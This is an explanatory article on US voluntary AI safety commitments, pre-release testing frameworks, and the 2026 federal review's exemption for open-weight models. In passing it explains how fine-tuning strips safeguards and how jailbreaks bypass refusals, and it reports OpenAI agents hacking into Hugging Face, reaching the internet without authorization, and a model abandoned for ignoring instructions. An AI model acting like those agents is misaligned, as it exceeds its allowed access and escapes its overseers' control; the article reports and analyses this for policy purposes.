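# Voluntary Safety Commitments and Open-Weight AI Models: The US Debate over an Exemption

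## What open-weight models and voluntary commitments are

US President Donald Trump ordered a voluntary federal review of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, so that government specialists could examine models before release. On August 4, White House officials told leading AI companies that the review would exclude open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in the Straits Times article *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

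### Weights, open and closed

A finished language model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers run the model on a vast number of examples and adjust the weights slightly after each batch, until the output is good. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing. Anyone who has the weights, a fairly short program to run them and enough computing power has a working model, and needs neither the training data nor further help from the developer.

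An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download. In August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with roughly 120 billion parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3 million downloads of the model a month from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

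A closed model is one that people can use only through a service run by the developer or a host licensed by the developer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is closed. Customers never hold the weights. They use the model through ChatGPT, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, or OpenAI's API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive replies. OpenAI first gave access to a limited group of organisations, as RTTNews reported in *OpenAI Introduces GPT-6 Astra With Major Advances In AI And Coding* (2026). It charges API customers by the amount of text that goes into and comes out of the model.

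Access can be divided into more levels than these two. Bengio and colleagues list seven, starting with models that outsiders cannot use at all and including chat applications, APIs, and APIs that let customers retrain the model on the developer's machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds another intermediate level, in which only approved researchers get access. The distinction that matters here is whether the general public can download the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws the same line, because the developer loses its remaining operational control once the public can download them. The term "open-weight" covers only models whose weights were published deliberately. A closed model's weights could also be stolen, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

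### What publication hands over

A person who has downloaded a model can run it on their own computers or rented servers. The prompts and replies stay there, which suits a hospital or law firm with confidential files. The developer charges nothing for this use, although the user still pays for the hardware. Private use also leaves little trace. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, points out that the billing records of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, do not include models running on private machines, so such records do not measure total use.

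The user can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples to suit it to a task or change its behaviour. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its own coding model on top of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot. According to Uren, Airbnb told congressional investigators that closed models gave it "limited flexibility" and open-weight ones "full flexibility". Other developers adapt open-weight models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical note-taking.

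Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards, which are measures that keep a model from giving dangerous help. Developers build some safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are separate programs, such as a filter that checks each request and reply and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing, and can switch off the filter or never install it.

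A user can also connect a downloaded model to a web browser, a code editor or other software and let it carry out long tasks as an agent. The user can combine it with other models, store its weights less precisely so that it runs on cheaper machines, and republish the result, altered or not. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists most of these uses and adds that none of them requires the developer's cooperation or knowledge. A licence may legally forbid some of them, but it does not stop the software from running.

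The developer of a closed model keeps a set of controls that do not travel with a download:

| Control | Closed model | Downloaded copy of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | The developer can check who its customers are, limit how much they use and suspend them | The user needs no account with the developer |
| Filters | They run on the provider's servers, out of the user's reach | The user decides whether to run them |
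| Logs | The developer can search records of use for signs of abuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Updates | One change on the servers reaches every user | Each holder of a copy decides whether to install a new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer can stop serving the model | Websites can delete their copies, but copies elsewhere keep working |

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not have recalled in the same way, since nothing reliably stops people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

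Safeguards on closed models can also fail. Users regularly find wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The developer of an open-weight model may also run a hosted service with accounts, filters and logs, but those controls don't apply to people who run copies of the model elsewhere.

### Open-weight and open-source

"Open-weight" and "open-source" have different meanings, but people often call all downloadable models "open source". Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, spoke of supporting American "open-source AI" in the same week that officials announced the exemption for open-weight models. Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, change and share under a licence with few conditions. A model has more parts than a program, and Bengio and colleagues call a model open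 source only if all its essential components (such as weights, code, training data and documentation) are public, on terms that let people use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. They note that specialists still disagree about exactly which components a developer must release.

By that standard, gpt-oss-120b is open-weight but not open-source. Its licence is permissive, but OpenAI did not publish the model's training data. Meta's Llama models are further from open-source, because their licence restricts some uses and Meta released the code for running them but not the code for training them. Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities released in 2025, counts as open-source because it comes with its weights, its training code and the means to reconstruct its training data. This difference matters a great deal to researchers who want to know where a model learned something,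 but it doesn't affect the controls in the table, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model.

A company can make both open and closed models. TechCentral.ie names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the major developers of closed models, and Meta, Nvidia, the French company Mistral and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot as makers of open ones. But OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra as a closed service and gives gpt-oss-120b away. That model and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, released in the same month, were the company's first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019. The exemption applies to individual models, so a company can have one product that falls within the federal review and another that doesn't.

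### What makes a commitment voluntary

A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that a developer makes, in public or in talks with a government, without being legally required to. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to design a framework through which developers "would be able to" offer their models for examination. The section's last paragraph rules out reading it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the law firm Fenwick found no enforcement mechanism in the order and no penalty for developers that stay out, but added that the federal government is a large customer for many of these systems, so refusing may still hurt a company.

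In September 2026, six companies made a second promise by signing a one-page safety agreement, known as the accord, at the White House. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT To Be The App Store For AI*. After a meeting on December 3, the White House announced that the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and "will aim" to have a committee of independent board members review their compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's report *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies' incentives to meet these dates are their reputations and their relations with the administration.

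Voluntary schemes can also exist alongside compulsory measures. The Congressional Research Service mentions in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the same administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Governments have several reasons to ask for voluntary commitments instead of legislating. Cairncross stressed speed in August, when he told a conference in Las Vegas that a set of regulations "would be obsolete 48 hours after" it was adopted. He also thought that regulation would strangle growth and innovation, and the executive order opens with a similar refusal to burden the industry. This preference is older than the current administration. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reviewed the policy options for open-weight models in 2024. In *Restrict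 the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NTIA staff described a general American habit of leaving new technologies alone, citing the Clinton administration's 1997 framework for internet commerce, which favoured industry self-regulation.

Officials may also not yet know enough to write a good rule. NTIA staff saw a period of monitoring as a way to build up the people and knowledge the government would need to respond well later. A rule restricting the publication of weights would also raise a First Amendment question, which a voluntary promise from a developer avoids. Several organisations told NTIA that the amendment's protection of free speech would cover the sharing of weights, just as some courts have held that it covers source code. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has argued that no such general right exists.

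The drawback of this approach is that a developer can decline to participate. The Congressional Research Service listed this among the possible gaps in the federal review, along with criteria that are too narrow and miss relevant models, and a review period too short to find the risks.

### The risks these promises address

Concern about cyberattacks led to the federal review, which measures only that risk. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the Critical level under the company's own safety rules. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. OpenAI released the model with added safeguards against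 advanced offensive work.

Biological and chemical weapons come next in most developers' safety policies. The fear is that a model could explain to a would-be attacker without expertise how to obtain, make or spread a dangerous agent. The Straits Times reported in *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said "sufficiently capable" AI tools could use publicly available materials to spread infectious diseases. In 2024, NTIA staff raised a related concern about models trained specifically on biological data.

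Finally, a model may act outside its instructions even when no user intends harm. Until recently, this worry was largely theoretical. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked into Hugging Face, and on September 20 another of the company's agents got onto the internet without authorization, after which OpenAI suspended part of its training work. Gulf News, in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*, also reported that the company had abandoned its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it frequently ignored instructions. To address this risk, the accord's signatories are to set up internal controls so that their models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways".

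### The federal bodies involved

The White House issued the executive order, decided on the exemption and brokered the accord. The National Security Agency (NSA) is an intelligence agency that specialises in intercepting communications and protecting government systems. Its director determines which models are capable enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models", the category the federal review is for. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests AI models. According to the law firm Taft, in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had all submitted models to CAISI before the order.

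Congress could make voluntary testing a legal requirement nationwide but has not done so. Members have several proposals, including the FRONTIER Act, which Democratic Representative Lori Trahan was revising in November 2026 to expand safety incident reporting. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, judged it still unclear how the new majority would approach AI.

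## How a pre-release commitment is meant to work

A developer that makes a pre-release commitment promises to take certain steps before and after releasing a new model. It first determines whether the model is powerful enough to need special care. If so, it lets testers examine the model, measures what it can do and adds safeguards to match. Someone then decides whether to release it. After release, the developer monitors how people use the model and corrects faults. An early mistake affects the later steps, because a model that isn't flagged as needing special care doesn't get tested.

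The best-known American promises of this kind date from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

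At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In a safety framework, a company lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them.

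CAISI has also made testing agreements with individual companies. It reached its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

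### Deciding which models count

Every scheme needs a rule for deciding which models require special treatment. In July 2023, the promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. A company that always trailed the leaders could have signed without ever having to test a model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that in September 2023 the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model that the signatory itself had produced.

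The Seoul commitments again set their scope by comparing models across the industry, covering general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. This means a dangerous model can drop out of scope because another developer has a better one. Open-weight models have mostly trailed the best closed models, so this wording would exclude many of them without mentioning weights.

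Companies' own frameworks use more specific triggers. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers a model if Meta used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it. It also covers a model that is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models, or the most advanced models anywhere, in cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, or escaping human control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous level of ability that existing safeguards don't address. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

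This step determines whether a model is in scope. In all of these schemes, the developer decides this for its own model, whereas under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director decides. A developer that wrongly judges its model out of scope, or chooses not to check, skips every later step. Outsiders may not notice, because an untested model has no test report.

### Access and tests

Outside experts and governments can examine a new model before release only if its developer gives them access. CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signs agreements with developers to get that access. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that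 evaluators can measure abilities the model would otherwise refuse to show. Evaluators can work in classified settings, and staff from other agencies may take part.

Companies have been slow to give evaluators the access they promised. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. Evaluators without early access first see a model when everyone else does, including attackers, so their warnings come too late to affect the release.

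OpenAI runs automated evaluations on every model in scope. For each evaluation, staff decide in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a dangerous level of capability. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can accept the results or order slower work, such as laboratory studies or red-teaming, in which human experts attack the model. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

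Meta ties a model's release to a test made up of several categories of simple hacking exercises. If the model has at least a 75% chance of solving the exercises in any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and delays the planned deployment until harder tests are complete. Without such results, a company has to guess which safeguards a model needs.

### Safeguards and the decision to release

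OpenAI's framework has two danger levels. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "Critical" capability could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent. Models at either level need adequate safeguards before deployment, and Critical models also need them during development.

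For these models, staff write a Safeguards Report. It matches each way the harm could happen with a safeguard and gives evidence that the safeguard works. To show that malicious users can't do severe harm, OpenAI may argue that the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands attempts to bypass those refusals. It may also argue that monitoring will catch abusers in time, or that only trustworthy people will have access. Monitoring and vetting do not cover people who run a downloaded copy.

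The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the framework's misuse safeguards for leaving it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Meta gives some numbers, but only as examples. For models above its lowest risk level, its criteria include safe responses on at least 80% of BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse questions that could help someone develop biological weapons. The threshold drops to 40% when testers use typical attacks to get round the refusals. Meta may raise these thresholds for more capable models or riskier deployments. A 40% threshold allows unsafe responses to up to 60% of the questions under attack, which is easier to accept when the company can also detect and suspend attackers.

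The company then decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides. Neither framework gives an outside body a veto. But the signatories in Seoul did limit their own discretion by promising, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

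OpenAI faced several such decisions in 2026. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI confirmed that rating on September 1 and released the model later that month. It held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's stricter requirements slow releases.

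On November 5, OpenAI began a staged release of GPT-6 Cyber, a model that specialises in finding security flaws and working out how to exploit them. A few customers it had vetted got access first, and OpenAI planned to extend access over the following weeks to everyone it had approved for advanced security work, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI had also reported 304 critical flaws in the widely used Linux operating system to its maintainers, along with proposed fixes. Each week of restricted access gives the maintainers more time to fix the flaws before a larger group can use the model to look for them.

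If a company skips the decision step, it releases the model because the launch date has arrived. It may still have run the tests, but nobody had to act on the results.

### Watching and correcting

After a release, the developer looks for misuse and for faults that the tests missed. OpenAI monitors its most advanced models in most settings where outsiders use them, and has promised to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. Meta has promised to update its published risk report promptly if a model is involved in a major incident. The 2023 signatories also agreed to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, on the grounds that some would remain after even thorough red-teaming.

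This step produces incident reports, repaired models and sometimes a withdrawal. The possibility of withdrawal affects how careful a company needs to be beforehand. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* rates the stakes of biological, chemical and cyber misuse as relatively low for models behind an API, because people would probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse, and the company could then stop serving the model. That argument doesn't apply to published weights. A company that neglects this step with a closed model leaves a known fault in service, but it can still change its mind later.

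### Published weights in the public commitments

The 2023 White House commitments mention weights only in connection with theft and leaks. Signatories promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" by limiting staff access, watching for insider threats and storing the weights securely. The commitments include no steps specific to publishing weights on purpose. But the promise to test covers "all major public releases of new models within scope", which includes releasing weights for download. Signatories had therefore promised the same red-teaming and public report for a sufficiently powerful open-weight model as for a closed one, but no additional tests for what users might do to the weights.

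The Seoul commitments also cover security for unreleased weights but not for published ones. They leave more room for judgement, since companies must consider the context in which they deploy a model and how it could foreseeably be misused. A company could reasonably conclude that an open release needs a stricter threshold, but it isn't required to.

Signatories that published weights saw no conflict with the Seoul commitments. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the release of the open-weight model Llama 3 as part of the company's progress on safety and innovation. Najwa Aaraj, chief executive of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, described the institute as "committed to open source its large language models".

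When NIST announced CAISI's 2026 agreements, it described evaluations before models become publicly available, assessments after deployment, and other research. It did not mention published weights, and nothing in the announcement would prevent a company from submitting a model for testing and then publishing its weights. Testing would be simpler after the weights were published, because CAISI could download the model like anyone else, whereas testing before release requires the developer's cooperation.

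### Open release in company frameworks

Meta and OpenAI address open release more directly than the governments' texts do. Meta's current framework, dated April 2026, lists five kinds of deployment: internal use, access for vetted outsiders, trials with a small percentage of users, release through Meta's own products, and "open release". Meta promises a public report for each closed or open release of a model the framework covers, and an update if it later publishes the weights of a closed model.

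Meta also adjusts its tests to the kind of release. If it is considering publishing the weights, it first trains the model further in the dangerous subject to estimate the most that a user could get out of it. When it checks safeguards, it assumes that an attacker can only send requests to a closed model but can also retrain an open-weight one. This makes the same pass mark harder to reach for an open release, which is appropriate because attackers will have more options.

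The framework replaced one that Meta (2025) published in February 2025. Meta changed the label for a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the label for the highest level from "Stop development" to "Develop with Mitigations". The change is smaller than the labels suggest, because Meta had already told staff in the old version to reduce the risk of such models to a moderate level. Meta also broadened the highest level. A model previously reached it only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, but the main test is now whether it could "substantially contribute" to one. More models should therefore count as dangerous, but Meta can release each one if it judges the safeguards good enough.

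The 2026 version also omits Meta's 2025 statement that it intended to continue releasing models openly, although Meta still calls sharing weights a source of transparency.

OpenAI's framework has no separate category for open release. It lists the release of weights among the changes that call for a new review if the existing reports no longer fit, even when the model has already passed a review. Under the framework, testers should also match their efforts to the access users will have, which includes fine-tuning when the weights are published.

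Another clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. The clause doesn't mention weights, but a powerful open-weight model would be the clearest reason to invoke it, since nobody could withdraw that model later. One company's open release could therefore loosen another company's promises about its closed models.

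Practice varies among developers that publish many of their models. Nvidia joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025 (MLex, 2025) and has published a framework. Mistral was one of the original signatories in 2024, but *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (updated December 2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, does not list it among the twelve companies with published frameworks.

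### Why a company might keep its word

Companies face no penalty for breaking a voluntary commitment, so compliance depends on other pressures, most obviously reputation. OpenAI and Meta have told the public what they will test and report, and they would lose the trust of customers, staff and governments if they visibly failed to do so. This pressure works only when failures are visible, but the 2023 signatories promised public reports on their models and no general account of how they were meeting the other commitments. Wang and colleagues identify this lack of monitoring as the main flaw in the design. Staff can partly make up for it by reporting problems. OpenAI allows any employee to raise concerns about violations of its framework, and Meta promises to protect those who report violations.

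Fenwick saw a reason to join the federal review in the government's influence as a customer. That influence matters much less to a developer that gives its models away and sells nothing to federal agencies.

Companies may also keep their commitments because they expect a law. The 2023 signatories intended theirs to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and the White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. A company that already tests its models can hope to influence the eventual rules, or to show that they are unnecessary. This incentive weakens when legislation looks unlikely. President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI in January 2025. Nobody cancelled the voluntary commitments, but the administration that had obtained them had left office.

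Some of these promises have since become legal duties. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new requirements, including a California law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) still described the voluntary Preparedness Framework as the foundation, with practices that go beyond legal requirements.

Breaking some promises can also violate older law. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, so a company that advertised safety tests it had never run could face a federal case. The threat of a case is most effective when the claim is precise. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken the 2023 promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", because nobody has defined what would count as keeping it.

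### What companies have done

Wang and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of compliance. They divided the wording of the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outside experts red-team its models. They then looked for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met each indicator, using only what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

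The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple, the last to sign, 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, took the top six places. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%.

The results for the testing steps are weaker than the overall average. Every company reported what its main model could do, which also helps promote the model, but only five published safety evaluations. Seven showed evidence of internal red-teaming. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered all the risk areas on the White House list. They were also the only companies that showed evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the institute that became CAISI.

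Security for model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. Wang and colleagues report the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another because they score the software company Palantir inconsistently. These scores are hard to interpret for companies that publish their weights. Meta scored zero, but the commitment protected weights only until their release, and Meta's leading models at the time were the downloadable Llama series.

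A low score in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of action, but the company may still have acted. Apart from promising public reports, the companies had never agreed to disclose how they met the commitments, and they may have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. High scores can also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for a relevant action even when the company was also doing something that undermined the commitment, and they gave an education programme as many points as a red-teaming exercise. The study also cannot show what the commitments achieved, because some companies would have tested their models without them.

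Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check, since each signatory promised to publish a framework by early 2025. METR counted twenty signatories and twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Of the original sixteen companies, IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were missing from METR's list. Missing the publication deadline is a fairly clear breach, but no penalty followed.

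OpenAI's Astra is a more recent case. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, and that it would halt development until it had specified safeguards for that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on August 18, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating and the required safeguards together. The company did add protections, but it was still deciding what its promise required while Astra was waiting for release.

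The table sets out the whole chain. The last column marks the steps that assume the developer still controls the model after release.

| Step | Who acts | What it produces | If someone skips it | Does it assume control after release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer, or the NSA's director in the federal review | A decision that the model is in scope | None of the later steps happens | No |
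| Access | The developer admits outside experts or CAISI | A version to test, often with safeguards removed | Governments learn about dangerous abilities after the public has the model | No |
| Tests | The developer's staff and outside evaluators | A report on what the model can do | The developer has to guess which safeguards it needs | Partly: users can change a downloaded model after the tests |
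| Safeguards | The developer | Trained refusals, filters and account checks, with evidence that they work | Dangerous abilities reach users unprotected | Yes for filters and account checks; partly for refusals, which fine-tuning can remove |
| Release decision | Company leaders | Approval, refusal or a staged release | The model goes out whatever the tests found | No for making the decision; yes for reversing it |
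| Monitoring | The developer, with reports from outsiders | Records of misuse and faults | Misuse continues unnoticed | Yes, except for what outsiders report |
| Correction | The developer | A repaired model, stronger safeguards or a withdrawal | Known faults stay in use | Yes |

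## The 2026 federal review and its exemption for open-weight models

The first step of the federal review determines which models are in scope, and it excludes open-weight models. Neither earlier US policy nor the text of Executive Order 14409 required this exemption. It comes from a framework that officials finished in August 2026 but did not publish, so outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended a White House briefing or heard about the briefing afterwards.

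### Policy from 2023 to 2025

In October 2023, President Joe Biden gave the Commerce Department until July 2024 to consult experts and recommend how to manage the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. The department reported on July 30. It saw "no need right now for restrictions", in the words of an Associated Press story carried by Fortune (2024).

NTIA's *Recommendations*, a chapter of that report, bases its policy advice on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other tools. The chapter concludes that the evidence about marginal risk is insufficient either to justify restricting weights or to rule out restrictions permanently.

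NTIA staff advised the government to monitor risks by listing specific dangers, choosing warning signs for each, setting a threshold for each sign and deciding in advance how it might respond if a model crossed one. If the marginal risks then substantially outweighed the benefits, the government could restrict access to the model or require a licence before release. The strictest restriction would keep the model from the public altogether, and a less strict one would let people use it only through a hosted service. The staff acknowledged that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

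They also wanted some models tested before their weights became widely available. They asked the government to set criteria for choosing those models and to publish the results as far as possible. Their main reason was that once an open-weight model with a dangerous ability is released, it may be impossible to remove that ability from circulation, so a restriction works best before release.

NTIA staff expected most new abilities to appear in closed models first. They called the time that open-weight models take to catch up the "policymaking runway" and recommended auditing advanced closed models, partly to predict what open-weight models would soon be able to do. By this reasoning, a federal review that covers only closed models still gives officials a warning about open-weight ones, but they need to decide what to do when a downloadable model with the same abilities is ready for release.

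The Trump administration was at least as favourable to open weights. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 described open-source and open-weight models as vital for innovation, academic research and the secure adoption of AI, according to a summary by the law firm Paul Hastings. It also directed CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models for signs of Communist Party narratives and censorship. So the administration was already prepared to test some models without their developers' cooperation, which is easy when anyone can download the weights.

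### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to set up the federal review. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) were in charge. The Commerce Department, which runs CAISI and its testing agreements, had only a consulting role.

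Paragraph (a) of the section, as printed in the Federal Register, calls for a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, to measure "advanced cyber capabilities". Officials use the benchmark to set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models are above it after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Officials may share the results with developers "as appropriate".

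Measuring ability directly avoids a problem that NTIA staff had noticed with rules based on a model's size. Biden's order had defined the models of concern partly as those with tens of billions of parameters. Meta then released an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which was too small to meet that definition but outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. A drawback of a classified benchmark is that developers cannot run it themselves to find out how their models score.

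Paragraph (b) describes a voluntary framework in which developers may ask the government whether a model still under development is above the threshold. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", under rules that protect the company's secrets and guard against theft by insiders. They can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

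The review is meant to give defenders a head start through early access, and Section 2 of the order suggests who might benefit. It calls on officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse in which government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.

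Paragraph (c) bars reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. The bar applies only to the interpretation of section 3, so agencies keep any powers they already have under other laws, such as export law. The paragraph also lists "publication" among the activities for which section 3 authorises no licence, which is the closest the order comes to mentioning open weights.

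The order never uses the terms "open-weight" or "open-source". Its threshold depends only on cyber capability, so the director of the NSA could have designated a sufficiently capable open-weight model under it. The officials who wrote the framework chose to exclude such models.

### Why the 30 days fit closed models better

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, which may be weeks before the public release, though news reports often described them as ending with the public release. For example, if a developer planned to give a closed model to several banks and utilities on October 1 and to the public on November 1, the government could have access from September 1. The partners would then have October to look for and repair flaws in their systems before the public could use the model.

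A developer of an open-weight model may not release it to trusted partners first. It can finish the model, upload the weights to a site such as Hugging Face and let everyone download them on the same day. There is then no partner release from which to count back 30 days. The developer could instead count back from the day of publication and still give the government a month. But without a partner release, a hospital would get the model at the same time as someone who wants to attack the hospital.

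A closed developer can also extend the middle stage. If the utilities need another two weeks to repair something, the company can keep the model restricted for that long, or suspend some users after the launch. Publishing a model's weights permanently ends the defenders' head start, so a mistake about how long they need does more harm with an open-weight release.

Still, the order doesn't prevent an open-weight developer from adding a stage for trusted partners. The developer could let them use the model on its own servers for a month and then publish the weights. The delay would put the developer at some disadvantage, particularly if a competitor was about to publish a similar model, but closed developers face the same problem. The wording of the 30-day clause may help explain why officials thought of the review as being for closed models, but it isn't a sufficient reason to exclude open-weight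 ones.

### What officials told companies on August 4

The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose at the time what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On Tuesday, August 4, officials went through it with companies at the White House.

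Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies attended, according to sources cited in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The attendees therefore included at least one major American developer of open-weight models, Nvidia.

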